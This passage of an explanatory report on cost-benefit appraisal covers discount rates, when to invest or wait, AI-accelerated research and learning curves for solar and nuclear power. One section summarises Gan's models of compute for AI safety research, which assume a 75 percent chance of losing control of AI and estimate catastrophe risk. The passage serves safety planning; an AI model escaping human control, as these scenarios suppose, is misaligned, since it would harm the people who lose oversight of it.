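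They would also end the special 1.5 percent rate for health. Officials would convert health gains into money, let the value of health rise as people get richer, and discount the result like any other benefit. If that value rises by 2 percent a year, the change would make little difference at a discount rate of 3.5 percent, because 3.5 minus 2 equals the old health rate of 1.5. At 3 percent, distant health gains would count for somewhat more than before.

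Their most debatable recommendation is that officials stop testing how results change with the discount rate. They argue that a department with several rates can pick whichever makes its project pass. Projects that affect later generations would instead come with a year-by-year list of undiscounted costs and benefits, so that ministers could consider fairness separately. The recommendation makes sense for a Treasury that has to rank hundreds of bids on equal terms. A foundation deciding on one grant has less reason to follow it, because the range of plausible rates is wide, and could usefully report the rate at which the project breaks even.

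The government adopted the main change quickly. On 4 September 2026 the Treasury announced that it would cut the rate from 3.5 to 3 percent to give transport, housing and social projects a "fairer hearing", according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). The chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the cut in the Budget on 28 October. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, University of York (2026) reports, and promised to reassess the rate every five years. Because ministers did not accept every recommendation, officials should take the rates for years after year 30 from the Treasury's updated guidance, not from the review.

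HM Treasury's *PM puts communities first in government investment rules shake up* (2026) presents the cut as a way to strengthen the case for transformational projects, the kind for which Freeman and Groom think a standard rate is least suitable.

Cutting the discount rate from 3.5 to 3 percent has a modest effect on ordinary projects. The example project from the start of this reference costs 100 and returns 15 a year from year 10 to year 30, and the cut raises its benefit-cost ratio from 1.62 to 1.77. If a project's only benefit is 100 pounds in year 30, the cut changes whether the benefit exceeds the cost only when the cost is between about 36 and 41 pounds. The cut also doesn't give departments more money to spend, so with a fixed budget its main effect is to move projects whose benefits come late up the list.

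### The American return to 7 percent

The United States has moved in the opposite direction. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending, rewrote Circular A-94, its guidance on benefit-cost analysis. The new default discount rate was 3.1 percent, with 2 percent for benefits that are certain plus 1.1 percent for risk, which is nearly what Freeman and Groom later proposed for Britain. In April 2025 the office's director, Russell Vought, revoked that version and restored the one from 1992 (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

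The 1992 guidance sets a rate of 7 percent after inflation, an estimate of what an average private investment earned before tax. This social opportunity cost has the weaknesses described above. It treats a project's whole cost as if it came out of private investment, and it includes a reward for bearing risk that many public projects don't carry. The rate also stays at 7 percent however distant the benefit, so it doesn't account for uncertainty about the rate itself.

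At 3.1 percent, the example project's benefits are worth $174 against a cost of $100. At 7 percent they are worth $88, so a federal agency would now turn down a project it would have approved in 2024. The higher rate reduces the value of research more than that of most other spending because the benefits of research come so late.

### Mistakes in using a discount rate

Analysts sometimes raise the discount rate to allow for obsolescence or disappointing results. This cuts late benefits too much and early ones too little. Suppose a new technology has a 20 percent chance of making a tunnel useless in year 5 and no chance of doing so later. The right correction is to cut expected benefits by 20 percent from year 5 on. Adding 1 percentage point to the discount rate instead cuts them by 5 percent in year 5 and 45 percent in year 60. Freeman and Groom therefore want the chance of obsolescence included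 in the forecast of benefits. The same goes for knowledge depreciation and the chance that research finds nothing.

Another common mistake is to discount benefits stated in today's prices at a nominal rate, which includes inflation, instead of a real rate, which does not. *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2026) lists 30-year rates for US government bonds of 4.1 percent nominal and 2.0 percent real. A benefit of 100 dollars at today's prices, due in year 30, has a present value of 55 dollars at the real rate, but using the nominal rate by mistake gives 30 dollars. Agencies judge public investments under the 7 percent rule and use these lower rates for narrower questions, such as whether to lease or buy a building.

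Even specialists compare real rates with nominal ones. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion among health economists, one speaker contrasts the Treasury's 3 percent with a five-year government bond yield of around 5 percent. Only the bond yield includes expected inflation, so the Treasury's rate looks much lower than the market's. Real yields in June 2026 were about 2 percent.

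An analyst can also count risk twice. One way to account for risk is to replace an uncertain benefit with the smaller sum that people would accept for certain. At a risk allowance of 1 percent a year, an expected 100 pounds in year 30 becomes about 75 pounds. That sum is already adjusted for risk, so the analyst should discount it at the risk-free rate of 2 percent, which gives 41 pounds. Discounting it at 3 percent adjusts for the same risk again and gives 31 pounds. Using a market return of 7 percent gives less than 10 pounds.

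An analyst who expects faster growth, from AI or anything else, has to raise the discount rate. If growth in consumption doubled from 1.5 to 3 percent a year, the Ramsey rule with μ at 1.25 would add about 1.9 points, taking the British rate from 3 to 4.9 percent. The present value of a fixed benefit of 100 pounds in year 30 would fall from 41 pounds to 24, because the people who receive it would be much richer. A forecast that uses rapid growth to increase the benefits but leaves the rate unchanged includes only the effect of growth that favours the project.

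Some benefits grow with incomes. An hour saved on a train journey, for example, is worth more to people who earn more. If a benefit rises exactly in line with consumption, faster growth raises both the benefit and the discount rate, and most of the effect cancels out. In the same example, the gap between the two rates widens by only 0.4 points. Before changing the rate, an analyst has to know whether the project's benefits are fixed, as with a set quantity of cheaper electricity, or will grow with the economy. Freeman and Groom found that some British departments were already assuming a different growth rate for their benefits from the one used in the official discount rate.

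## Deciding whether to start now or wait

A project can pass a cost-benefit test and still be worth more if it starts later. The calculations so far have compared spending the money now with never spending it, but most funders could also spend it next year. Delay usually postpones the benefits, and somebody else may take the opportunity first. But tools may get cheaper, or the funder may learn something that would change the decision.

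### When tools improve without the funder

Computing is the simplest case. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking 1999 paper by Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, works out when someone with a fixed budget should put off a long calculation. It assumes that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months.

Suppose a job would take W months on a computer bought today. Someone who waits s months gets a computer 2^(s/18) times as fast, so the job finishes after

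s + W × 2^(−s/18) months

Each month of waiting adds a month at the start and shortens the calculation. The first month of waiting shortens it by about W × ln 2 / 18, which is W / 26. That is more than a month only if W is above 26, so anyone with a shorter job should start at once. With a longer job, it pays to keep waiting until a new computer could finish it in 26 months:

Best wait = 26 × ln(W / 26)

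Finishing time = 26 × (1 + ln(W / 26))

A job that would take 60 months if started now is best started in about 22 months. It would then finish about 48 months from now, a year earlier.

| Months the job would take on today's computer | Best wait (months) | Finishes after (months) | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| 40 | 11 | 37 | 3 |
| 60 | 22 | 48 | 12 |
| 120 | 40 | 66 | 54 |
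| 240 | 58 | 84 | 156 |

The exact starting date matters little. The 60-month job finishes 50 months from now if its owner waits 12 months to start, and 51 months from now if the owner waits 36. For other rates of progress, waiting leads to an earlier finish if the job would take more than about 1.44 times the doubling time when started now.

Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, applied similar reasoning to a voyage to Barnard's Star, six light years away. If ships keep getting faster, a later crew may overtake one that leaves today, so every generation has a reason to stay at home. Kennedy called this an incentive trap and showed that waiting eventually stops helping. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his result that, with growth of 1.4 percent a year, the best time to leave is in about 635 years, on a journey of 145 years, and crews that leave after that arrive later.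 In a passage reproduced on the blog Centauri Dreams, Kennedy also called it irrational to delay past that date in the hope of a breakthrough, because one discovery is unlikely to change the overall rate of growth much. The result depends on the growth forecast, however, and growth of 1.4 percent a year for 635 years multiplies a quantity by almost 7,000.

Both calculations assume that early starters keep the tools they started with. A spacecraft can't change engines on the way, but a researcher who rents computing power can move to faster machines as they appear. The 60-month job, started today, would then take 26 × ln(1 + 60/26), or about 31 months, and waiting would only delay the finish. If the monthly rent stays the same, waiting 22 months could still save money, because the job would need 18 months of computing instead of 31, but it would finish about nine months later.

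Companies that buy equipment usually can't switch so easily. Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2021), in *Investment Timing and Technological Breakthroughs*, cite a suggestion by the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg that steam engines spread slowly in shipping partly because buyers expected better ones. In their model, a firm that can buy today's technology or wait for a breakthrough always demands a higher return from today's technology than it would if nothing better were coming. But if a technology gets cheaper only because people buy it, its price won't fall while everyone waits.

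### When news arrives without the funder

Waiting can also be worthwhile because the funder learns something before committing. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of being able to decide later with more information. The lecture slides *TIØ 1* (Siddiqui, 2011) work through the standard example, which comes from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck.

A factory costs 1,600 to build and produces one unit a year forever at no running cost. The unit sells for 200 this year. Next year the price will change to either 300 or 100, with equal probability, and stay there. The discount rate is 10 percent.

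The expected price is 200 in every year, so building now is worth −1,600 + 200 + 200/0.1, or 600, and the project passes the usual test. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected gain is ½ × (−1,600/1.1 + 300/0.1), or about 773.

| | Price rises to 300 | Price falls to 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 1,600 | −400 | 600 |
| Wait a year, build only if the price rises | 1,545 | 0 | 773 |

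If the price rises, waiting costs the firm 55, because it loses 200 of income in the first year and gains 145 by paying for the factory later. If the price falls, waiting saves it 400. On average, the firm gains about 173 by waiting, and this is the value of being able to wait.

This factory would pass the usual test at any cost below 2,200. When the firm can wait, building now is better only if the cost is below about 1,283, so the benefits have to be at least 1.7 times the cost. Making the good outcome better doesn't change this, because waiting is valuable for the loss the firm avoids when the news is bad. If the higher price were 500 instead of 300, both plans would be worth 1,000 more and waiting would still be ahead by 173.

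Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, stresses that the case for waiting depends on two conditions: the firm can't get its money back, and it can postpone the decision. In the factory example, the firm would do at least as well by building now if it could sell the factory for 1,480 or more after the product's price fell. The same is true if there is more than a 22 percent chance that a rival will take the whole market during the year of waiting.

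Waiting also makes sense only if the news comes soon. If the price stayed at 200 for four years before settling at 300 or 100, waiting to find out would be worth only 581, less than the 600 from investing now. A funder considering research with a 20-year lag would seldom want to wait until it knew how large demand would be.

In many markets the news never stops coming, because the value of a project drifts up and down every year. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found the best rule for a firm that can invest at any time but can't undo it. The firm should wait until the present value of the benefits reaches a fixed multiple of the cost:

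Multiple = ε / (ε − 1), where ε is the positive solution of ½σ²ε(ε − 1) + αε = ρ

Here σ is the volatility of the benefits (the standard deviation of their yearly percentage change), α is their yearly trend and ρ is the discount rate. With a discount rate of 4 percent, no trend and a volatility of 20 percent, ε is 2 and the firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. McDonald and Siegel considered values like these surprisingly ordinary. If there is also a 5 percent chance each year that the opportunity disappears, the firm should wait only until the benefits are about 1.6 times the cost.

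They apply the rule to public projects using the example of a canal through Florida's Everglades wetlands. The government can postpone the canal for as long as it likes, but once it builds the canal it can't restore the wetland. A benefit-cost ratio slightly above 1 is therefore a poor reason to build the canal this year.

### When only the work brings the news

In the factory example, the price changes whether or not the firm builds anything. Research is usually different, because waiting does not show whether a drug works.

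Suppose a project has a first stage that costs 20 dollars and a second that costs 80. The finished project is equally likely to be worth 150 dollars or 10, and the first stage shows which. A funder who has to commit to both stages up front would pay 100 dollars for an expected benefit of 80, and should refuse. A funder who can stop after the first stage pays 20 dollars, then pays the other 80 only if the project will be worth 150. The expected gain is −20 + ½ × 70, or 15 dollars, so the first stage is worth paying for.

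In *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, Weitzman, Newey and Rabin criticised the debate in the United States about making liquid fuel from coal. Politicians were arguing about whether to launch a crash programme to build a large industry, but Weitzman and his assistants thought the question should have been whether the fuel was promising enough to justify further investigation. Estimates of its cost ran from 24 to 80 dollars a barrel. On the paper's figures for 1980, development was worth continuing to fund even if the fuel seemed likely to cost up to 11 dollars a barrel more than imported oil.

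The general rule is in Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*. Their project has many small stages, pays nothing until the last one, and can stop at any point. They assume that uncertainty about the benefit shrinks in proportion to the cost still to come. If C is the expected cost of finishing, μ the expected benefit and σ the standard deviation of the benefit, the project is worth starting when

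C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

where Y is a normally distributed number with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average of Y over the cases in which it is at least μ. With almost no uncertainty, the rule is the usual one that the benefit must exceed the cost. If C and σ are both 100, however, the project is worth starting once its expected benefit is above about 30. If σ is more than 1.25 times C, starting can be right even when the expected benefit is negative, because the funder would stop before collecting a loss.

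These results depend on the funder stopping when the news is bad, which is harder than it sounds. They also show that uncertainty alone doesn't favour delay. Uncertainty about a market price is a reason to wait, because the price will become known with time, but uncertainty about whether a technique works is a reason to begin if the first steps are cheap and informative. The two cases can also overlap. If the factory's owner could learn the future price only by running a year-long trial, the trial would be worth up to 173.

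### Work that loses value if it comes late

Some early work is valuable because it helps later work. Toby Ord made this argument in "The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk", a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

Ord starts with a reason to delay, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, so early specialised work may go into the wrong problem or the wrong approach. Somebody may also do the same work later anyway, with better tools.

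He then gives four reasons to start early:

- Course setting: if a large effort is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it early saves more.
- Self-improvement: a skill or a better-run organisation pays off for longer if it comes sooner.
- Growth: money can earn a return, and an hour spent recruiting might bring in a hundred hours of other people's work later.
- Serial depth: some steps have to follow one another, as the floors of a skyscraper do, and extra workers can't make up for a late start.

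When research steps must be done in order, there is a latest date by which work can start. If a result is needed in ten years and takes six successive steps of at least a year each, work has to begin by the end of year four, whatever the budget. Ord was least sure of this reason for starting early, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of only a couple of years.

One philosopher concluded that people should set direction and build general resources first, and leave most specialised research until later. He thought it plausible that specialised research done too early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that early work on setting direction or building resources is worth ten times as much. These are guesses, and he thought some specialised research has to come early because it shows whether a danger is real and gives the field enough credibility to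 attract others. One reader replied that a new field attracts the people it needs by doing interesting research, and that hands-on work teaches things that planning can't.

The argument also depends on knowing roughly how much time is left. In 2014 Ord used a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and he concluded that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. Forecasters now expect such AI much sooner, so anyone who had planned to begin specialised work in the 2030s might be too late. In the later *Broad Timelines*, Ord argued that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan their combined work with that uncertainty in mind.

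### Research that AI may soon do more cheaply

AI could make research much cheaper within a few years, so whether to wait is a relevant question for laboratories in any field that can use AI. The most direct measurement is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which gave AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. The model being tested chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate AI agent, the same in every attempt, wrote the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip.

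Jaffe and Sherburn compared AI models with 24 human experts, taking the best human attempt on each problem. A model scores 2 if it reaches the same result with half the computing time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an average human attempt. Among the best models, the score has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

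Suppose a team is planning a year of experiments that have to run one after another, and AI models double in speed every three months. If the team had to choose one model at the start and keep it, waiting would save time on any project longer than 4.3 months. This team would finish soonest by waiting 4.4 months, for a total of 8.7 months. But most teams can switch models whenever a better one comes out. By starting now and switching, this team would finish in less than six months.

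If AI speeds up only the experiments, and they make up half of the year's work, the order of the work matters more than the starting date. A team could spend the first six months on the other half, perhaps recruiting patients or collecting samples, and then run the experiments in six weeks.

That calculation is optimistic. The three-month trend amounts to a sixteenfold improvement each year and rests on less than a year of model releases. The models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, have improved much more slowly relative to the experts', doubling every 14.6 months. On that trend, a team tied to one model should immediately start any project shorter than about 21 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems that are easy to check and give quick feedback, unlike much scientific research.

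Their test also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on, which they count as part of research taste. So evidence that AI is getting better at running experiments is a weak reason to delay decisions about a field's direction. It is a better reason to delay buying large amounts of routine experimental work, if nothing else depends on the results yet.

### Two models of when an AI lab should wait

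The economist Li Gan published two models in November 2026 that show how a few assumptions can change the value of delay. In both, a lab divides its computing between research that makes its AI more capable, safety research, and serving customers. Both start when AI can fully automate software engineering and end when it outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work, which takes 18 months if nobody slows down. Many of the numbers, including a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI if development continues at full speed, are judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results are scenarios rather than estimates.

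Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise to limit both danger and delay. In the paper's scenario, a lab's computing doubles every six months, and at full speed the lab spends half of it on capability research. Because its computing quadruples in a year, the lab can start that research a year late and repeat every step with one eighth of its computing. It reaches each milestone exactly a year late, and in the meantime it can put almost all of its remaining computing into safety research. This plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, even if safety research is about 30 percent less productive than Gan's central assumption. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services.

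Gan's second paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), uses the same basic equations to compare taking computing for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. Once the lab reaches the end point, it no longer needs capability research. If customers can use the computing this frees, their share rises from 45 to 95 percent, and every month of delay postpones that gain. It is then better to take the extra safety computing from customers and keep capability research on schedule. If customers can't use the freed computing, they lose much less from delay, and it is better to slow capability research. The better choice switches when customers' share after the end point is 63.5 percent.

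| Assumption | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' share of computing after the end point | Returns to 45% | 95% in the main case |
| Limit on what customers may lose | None; Gan reports the loss separately | 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months |
| Longest delay allowed | 12 months, and the main plan uses all of it | 12 months, but the loss to customers is the tighter limit |

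In the first model, delay looks better mainly because finishing brings customers no extra computing and their losses have no cap. The same delay would cost a lab more if its customers were waiting for more computing.

In both models, safety research should come early, and this result also follows from an assumption. Capability research speeds up with the amount of computing it uses, which grows while the lab waits. The speed of safety research depends on its share of the lab's computing, so it gains nothing from that growth. Gan notes in the second paper that one reason for doing safety research early disappears if safety research also speeds up with the amount of computing.

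Safety knowledge also reduces the danger from every model that comes after it, so a late start leaves earlier models less protected. In the first paper, Gan tests whether better AI tools would make it worth waiting. A 12-month pause for safety research works best at the beginning, even if stronger models eventually make that research three times as productive. Waiting helps noticeably only if, in addition, half of the early knowledge stops being useful as models get stronger. In that case, the best time to start the pause is month 9, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 27 percent instead of 30.

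The computing job at the start of this section is different because it is worth nothing until it finishes, so its owner loses only time by delaying it. A funder deciding whether AI is a reason to wait should ask whether a project is like that job or whether its early results would make later work safer or better, as early safety research does in Gan's models.

### Three questions about a year's delay

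Waiting can make sense when a project's cost will fall without the funder's involvement. The example project from the start of this report costs 100 dollars and has benefits worth 177 dollars at a 3 percent discount rate, so its net value is 77 dollars. If a year's delay makes every benefit payment arrive a year later, waiting is worthwhile when the cost falls by more than about 2.3 percent in that year. If the benefits will end on a fixed date, perhaps because a replacement is coming, the delay permanently loses the first payment, and the cost has to fall by at least 8.5 percent. A funder who can start now and switch to better tools later has even less reason to wait.

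Information is worth waiting for only if it will arrive soon without the funder's involvement, could change the decision, and concerns spending that can't be recovered. If the information comes only from doing the work, the funder should estimate the cost of the cheapest first step that would reveal it, and judge that step separately from the whole project.

Delaying a project by a year usually loses about a year of benefits, but sometimes it loses the whole opportunity, as when a rival takes the market. If somebody else would soon do the work anyway, waiting loses only the benefits of having the result sooner. If other people's work depends on the result, the loss includes their delay too. A funder who can't estimate the loss can still calculate how large it would have to be to cancel the savings from waiting, and then judge whether a loss of that size is likely.

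## Early purchases that lower later costs

When a technology gets cheaper only because people buy it, someone has to buy early at a loss. To judge whether an early purchase is worthwhile, an appraiser needs to know how much the early buyers will overpay and how much of the later fall in cost their purchases will cause.

### Wright's law

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building a given model of aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time the number built doubled. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) gives the standard form of this rule, now known as Wright's law:

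c = c₀ × (z / z₀)^(−α)

Here c₀ is the unit cost today, z₀ is the number of units made so far, and c is the unit cost once that number reaches z. The exponent α measures how strongly cost responds to cumulative production. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−α), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−α). A learning rate of 20 percent corresponds to an α of about 0.32.

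An experience curve is any plot of cost against cumulative output, whatever its shape. For some technologies, the curve doesn't fall at all. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) uses "Wright's law" only for the claim that the curve follows this formula.

### What the early buyers pay

Suppose a new technology costs 100 dollars a unit and a competing product does the same job for 50. At a learning rate of 20 percent, halving the cost takes ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1 doublings, so cumulative output has to reach 8.6 times its starting level. Until then, buyers pay a premium over the competing price, which starts at 50 dollars a unit and shrinks to nothing. For each unit made before the start, the total premium is

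c₀ × (k^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α) − p × (k − 1)

where p is the competing price and k is the 8.6. The first part, 488 dollars, is what buyers spend. The second, 381 dollars, is what the competing product would have cost them. The difference is 107 dollars, a little more than today's price of one unit. If producers have made a million units so far, closing the gap costs 107 million dollars. If they have made a thousand, it costs 107,000.

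| Learning rate | Doublings needed | Multiple of starting output | Premium per unit already made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 96 | $789 |
| 15% | 4.3 | 19 | $214 |
| 20% | 3.1 | 8.6 | $107 |
| 25% | 2.4 | 5.3 | $68 |

If a funder buys a new technology until its unit cost halves, and that cost falls 10 percent with each doubling of cumulative production instead of the expected 20, the funder pays a total premium over the halved cost more than seven times as large as planned. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) found that the costs of 53 technologies fell at very different rates, so an average across technologies is a poor guide to any one of them.

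Once the costs are equal, further learning produces savings. In the 20 percent case, without discounting, these savings offset the premium when cumulative output reaches about 22 times its starting level. If cumulative output grows by 30 percent a year, the costs become equal after about 8 years, and the buyers as a group break even after about 12.

### Who paid for solar panels

For decades, solar panels sold in a series of niche markets whose customers cared less about price, as Nemet describes in *Solar Photovoltaics* (2012). In the 1960s and 1970s, the US space programme and the Department of Defense bought more than half of the world's panels, because solar could compete in orbit even at over 200 dollars a kilowatt-hour.

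In the 1970s the US government also bought solar panels in blocks, requiring lower prices and higher efficiencies over time. Module costs fell fivefold between 1974 and 1981, according to Science|Business' *How cheap solar power could have arrived decades ago* (2024). The Reagan administration then cut the solar programme by 90 percent in three years, and the block purchases ended in 1985. Purchases by calculator and watch makers, telephone companies with remote relay stations and owners of off-grid homes kept the industry growing until the late 1990s.

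Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in 1994 and phased the subsidy out over ten years on a published schedule. Installation costs fell by more than 65 percent over that decade (MacroPolo, 2021). In *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, Nemet (2019) argues that the schedule mattered as much as the money, because a company builds a large factory only if it expects customers for years. Germany followed in 2000 with a feed-in tariff, a guaranteed price for solar electricity, which quadrupled the market, according to Nemet. Chinese entrepreneurs, nearly all of them trained in Australia, then built much larger factories, and from 2013 China was also the biggest buyer.

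Adjusted for inflation, the price of solar panels fell from 106 dollars a watt to 38 cents in about four decades, according to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*. ITRPV (2026), the solar industry's yearly technology roadmap, puts the average price at 9 cents a watt at the end of 2025.

Estimates of the learning rate vary. Our World in Data gives 20 percent, and *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) gives 26.7 percent. ITRPV gives 26 percent for 1976 to 2025, but 40.8 percent for 2006 to 2025. In the example above, a learning rate of 40.8 percent would cut the premium from 107 dollars to 28 dollars.

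The highest figure is probably a poor forecast. These studies use selling prices, and sellers cut prices sharply in 2023 and 2024, when they could make far more panels than customers were buying. Even at the end of 2025, factories could make about 1,460 gigawatts of panels a year and shipped 706. Prices can also rise while technology improves. Panels got more expensive between 2005 and 2007, and Nemet attributes roughly half of the increase to materials and the rest to subsidies that made buyers willing to pay more.

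The average price of solar panels rose by about a cent a watt in 2025, after the Chinese government intervened in the market. In September 2026 Chinese panels cost 11 cents a watt and American ones 30 cents, according to *Solar Panel Prices 2026* (Fazal 2026). By December the American price had passed 40 cents under new import rules (*US module prices reach over $0.40/W after Section 232 rules* 2026). *European solar module and inverter prices rose in October* (Touriño Jacobo 2026) reports an increase after two months of falls. Tariffs and gluts affect what a buyer pays in a given year, and Wright's law does not predict either.

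The next doubling will also take longer. Manufacturers had shipped 3,178 gigawatts in total by the end of 2025, and at 706 gigawatts a year they would need four and a half years to double that. At a 26 percent learning rate, the doubling would lower the price from 9 cents to about 7 cents.

### Whether buying causes the fall

Costs can fall as cumulative output grows even if early purchases do nothing to lower them. Low prices attract customers, so cheaper panels may cause the growth in output. Progress outside the manufacturers may also reduce costs. Solar manufacturers took wire saws from the tyre industry and purified silicon from chip makers, and universities and government laboratories achieved 10 of the 16 advances in cell efficiency that Nemet counts since 1980. He attributes almost all of the fall in panel costs to bigger factories, better efficiency and cheaper silicon, and only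 a small part to workers and managers learning on the job.

Suppose a product's cost falls 7.2 percent a year regardless of how much anyone buys, and its cumulative output happens to double every three years. Its experience curve will show a learning rate of 20 percent, meaning that cost falls 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output. A funder who concluded from the curve that buying more lowers the cost would pay for a decline that would have happened anyway.

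Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Wright's law with the main alternative, a generalised Moore's law in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. They collected data on 62 technologies, covering 10 to 39 years each. For each technology, they fitted six formulas to the data up to some past year and checked the forecasts against the later data. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The formula that combined time and production forecast so badly that they dropped it.

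Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative output grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, which makes Wright's law and Moore's law nearly equivalent. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) explains that this pattern is so common because a running total smooths out the good and bad years. The result from Nagy and colleagues supports using past trends to forecast costs, but it does little to show a government whether its own orders will lower them.

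To separate the effect of production on costs from the effect of time, economists need a case in which output both rises and falls. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production in the Second World War. Orders depended mostly on what the armed forces needed, so low prices were not the main reason for high output. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car began in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling.

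They fitted a formula with both causes:

c = c₀ × z^(−b) × exp(−at)

Here b is the effect of cumulative output z, and a is the rate at which cost falls with time alone. The table shows their estimates of b converted into learning rates.

| Data | Learning rate, ignoring time | Learning rate, allowing for time | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 33% |
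| Unit cost of 523 military products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, seven army branches | 12% | 7% | 54% |

They conclude that production and time mattered about equally. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reaches the same conclusion.

This wartime evidence is much better than an ordinary experience curve, but some of it is fragile. In the contract data, the effect of production on cost disappears when each branch is given its own time trend, though the estimate is then too imprecise to rule out the original figure. The effect also varied widely between products. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly data on research spending, so the estimated effect of production may include the effects of research and new equipment that came with large orders. Most wartime factories also made fixed designs in huge numbers, so the results may not apply to an industry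 that keeps changing its product.

The value of an early order depends heavily on how much of the fall in cost comes from production rather than the passage of time. In the 20 percent example, buying one extra unit today costs a premium of 50 dollars and makes every later unit slightly cheaper. If cumulative output is growing by 30 percent a year anyway and production causes all of the fall in cost, the savings to later buyers over 20 years have a present value of about 66 dollars at a 3 percent discount rate, so the order is worth making. If time causes half of the fall, the savings are about 33 dollars, less than the premium.

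The premium also depends on how quickly the orders are placed. If half of the cost decline comes from the passage of time, production alone has a learning rate of only about 11 percent. A crash programme to close the whole cost gap at once would then pay a premium of about 640 dollars per unit already made, six times the figure in the table. Spreading the orders over several years would allow time for the other half of the decline, at no extra cost.

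### Models that assume the improvement is free

Many energy models wrongly give early purchases no credit for lowering later costs. *Optimising for the long game* (Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 308 studies that used a model to find the cheapest way to supply energy over several decades. Only 14 of them, or 5 percent, let the cost of a technology depend on how much of it people build. For another 18 percent, the reviewers couldn't tell whether the cost depended on this.

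Most other models take a forecast of future costs as given. If solar power will be cheap in 2040 whatever happens in 2030, the cheapest plan is to put off buying it. But if every country waited, the forecast would be wrong, because solar power gets cheaper as more of it is built. Modellers often work around this by limiting how fast each technology can grow, which produces more plausible plans but leaves out the reason to buy early. They do this partly because a model is much harder to solve when its costs depend on how much is built.

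A fixed forecast is a reasonable shortcut for a small country, whose orders hardly affect the world price. It is harder to defend in a global model, which about a tenth of the studies used.

### Technologies that never got cheap enough

Nuclear power is the standard example of costs that rose with experience. In "The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-up" (2010), Arnulf Grubler found that French reactors became substantially more expensive to build as France built more, even with standardised designs and stable regulation. Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque later found a smaller increase using figures from the French national auditor. They also found that costs fell when builders repeated the same type and size of reactor, but France kept moving to larger, more complex ones.

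If cost rises by 10 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, the buyers in the 100-dollar example never reach the competing price. By the time cumulative output is 8.6 times its starting level, a unit costs about 134 dollars, and the buyers have paid a total premium of about 550 dollars for each unit that had been made at the start. Technologies with steep learning curves tend to consist of many small units made in factories to a settled design, according to Science|Business, which draws on Nemet's work. Reactors, by contrast, have usually been large and built on site.

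An early purchase can also fail because the competing product gets cheaper. In 1980 the US Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to subsidise the kind of coal-based fuel industry that Weitzman and his assistants had warned against rushing into. Oil prices then fell, and Congress closed the corporation in 1986. Something similar happened to thin-film solar panels, which use less material than silicon panels and suit mass production. Silicon panels kept improving, and thin film had only about 2 percent of the market in 2025.

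The premium formula assumes that the competing price stays at 50 dollars. If that price falls by 3 percent a year while the newcomer's output grows by 30 percent a year, the costs become equal after about 13 years instead of 8, and the premium rises from 107 dollars to 246.

### When rivals use the learning

Early buyers can also make a technology cheap and still lose money. In a study of memory chips cited by Lafond and colleagues, Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found that firms learned a great deal from their competitors' production, including that of competitors abroad. German subsidies helped create a mass market for solar power, but when Germany wound them down in the early 2010s, several leading German manufacturers went bankrupt, including the once dominant Q-Cells. Chinese companies took over most of the industry.

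Germany's early solar purchases helped lower panel prices worldwide, and German households eventually got cheap panels too. A government that counts only the benefits to its own residents would have less reason to pay the early premium. Germany has about 4 percent of the world's installed solar capacity, according to Philipps and Warmuth. If an extra early unit carries a premium of 50 dollars and saves later buyers 66 dollars, a country that makes 4 percent of later purchases receives less than 3 dollars of those savings.

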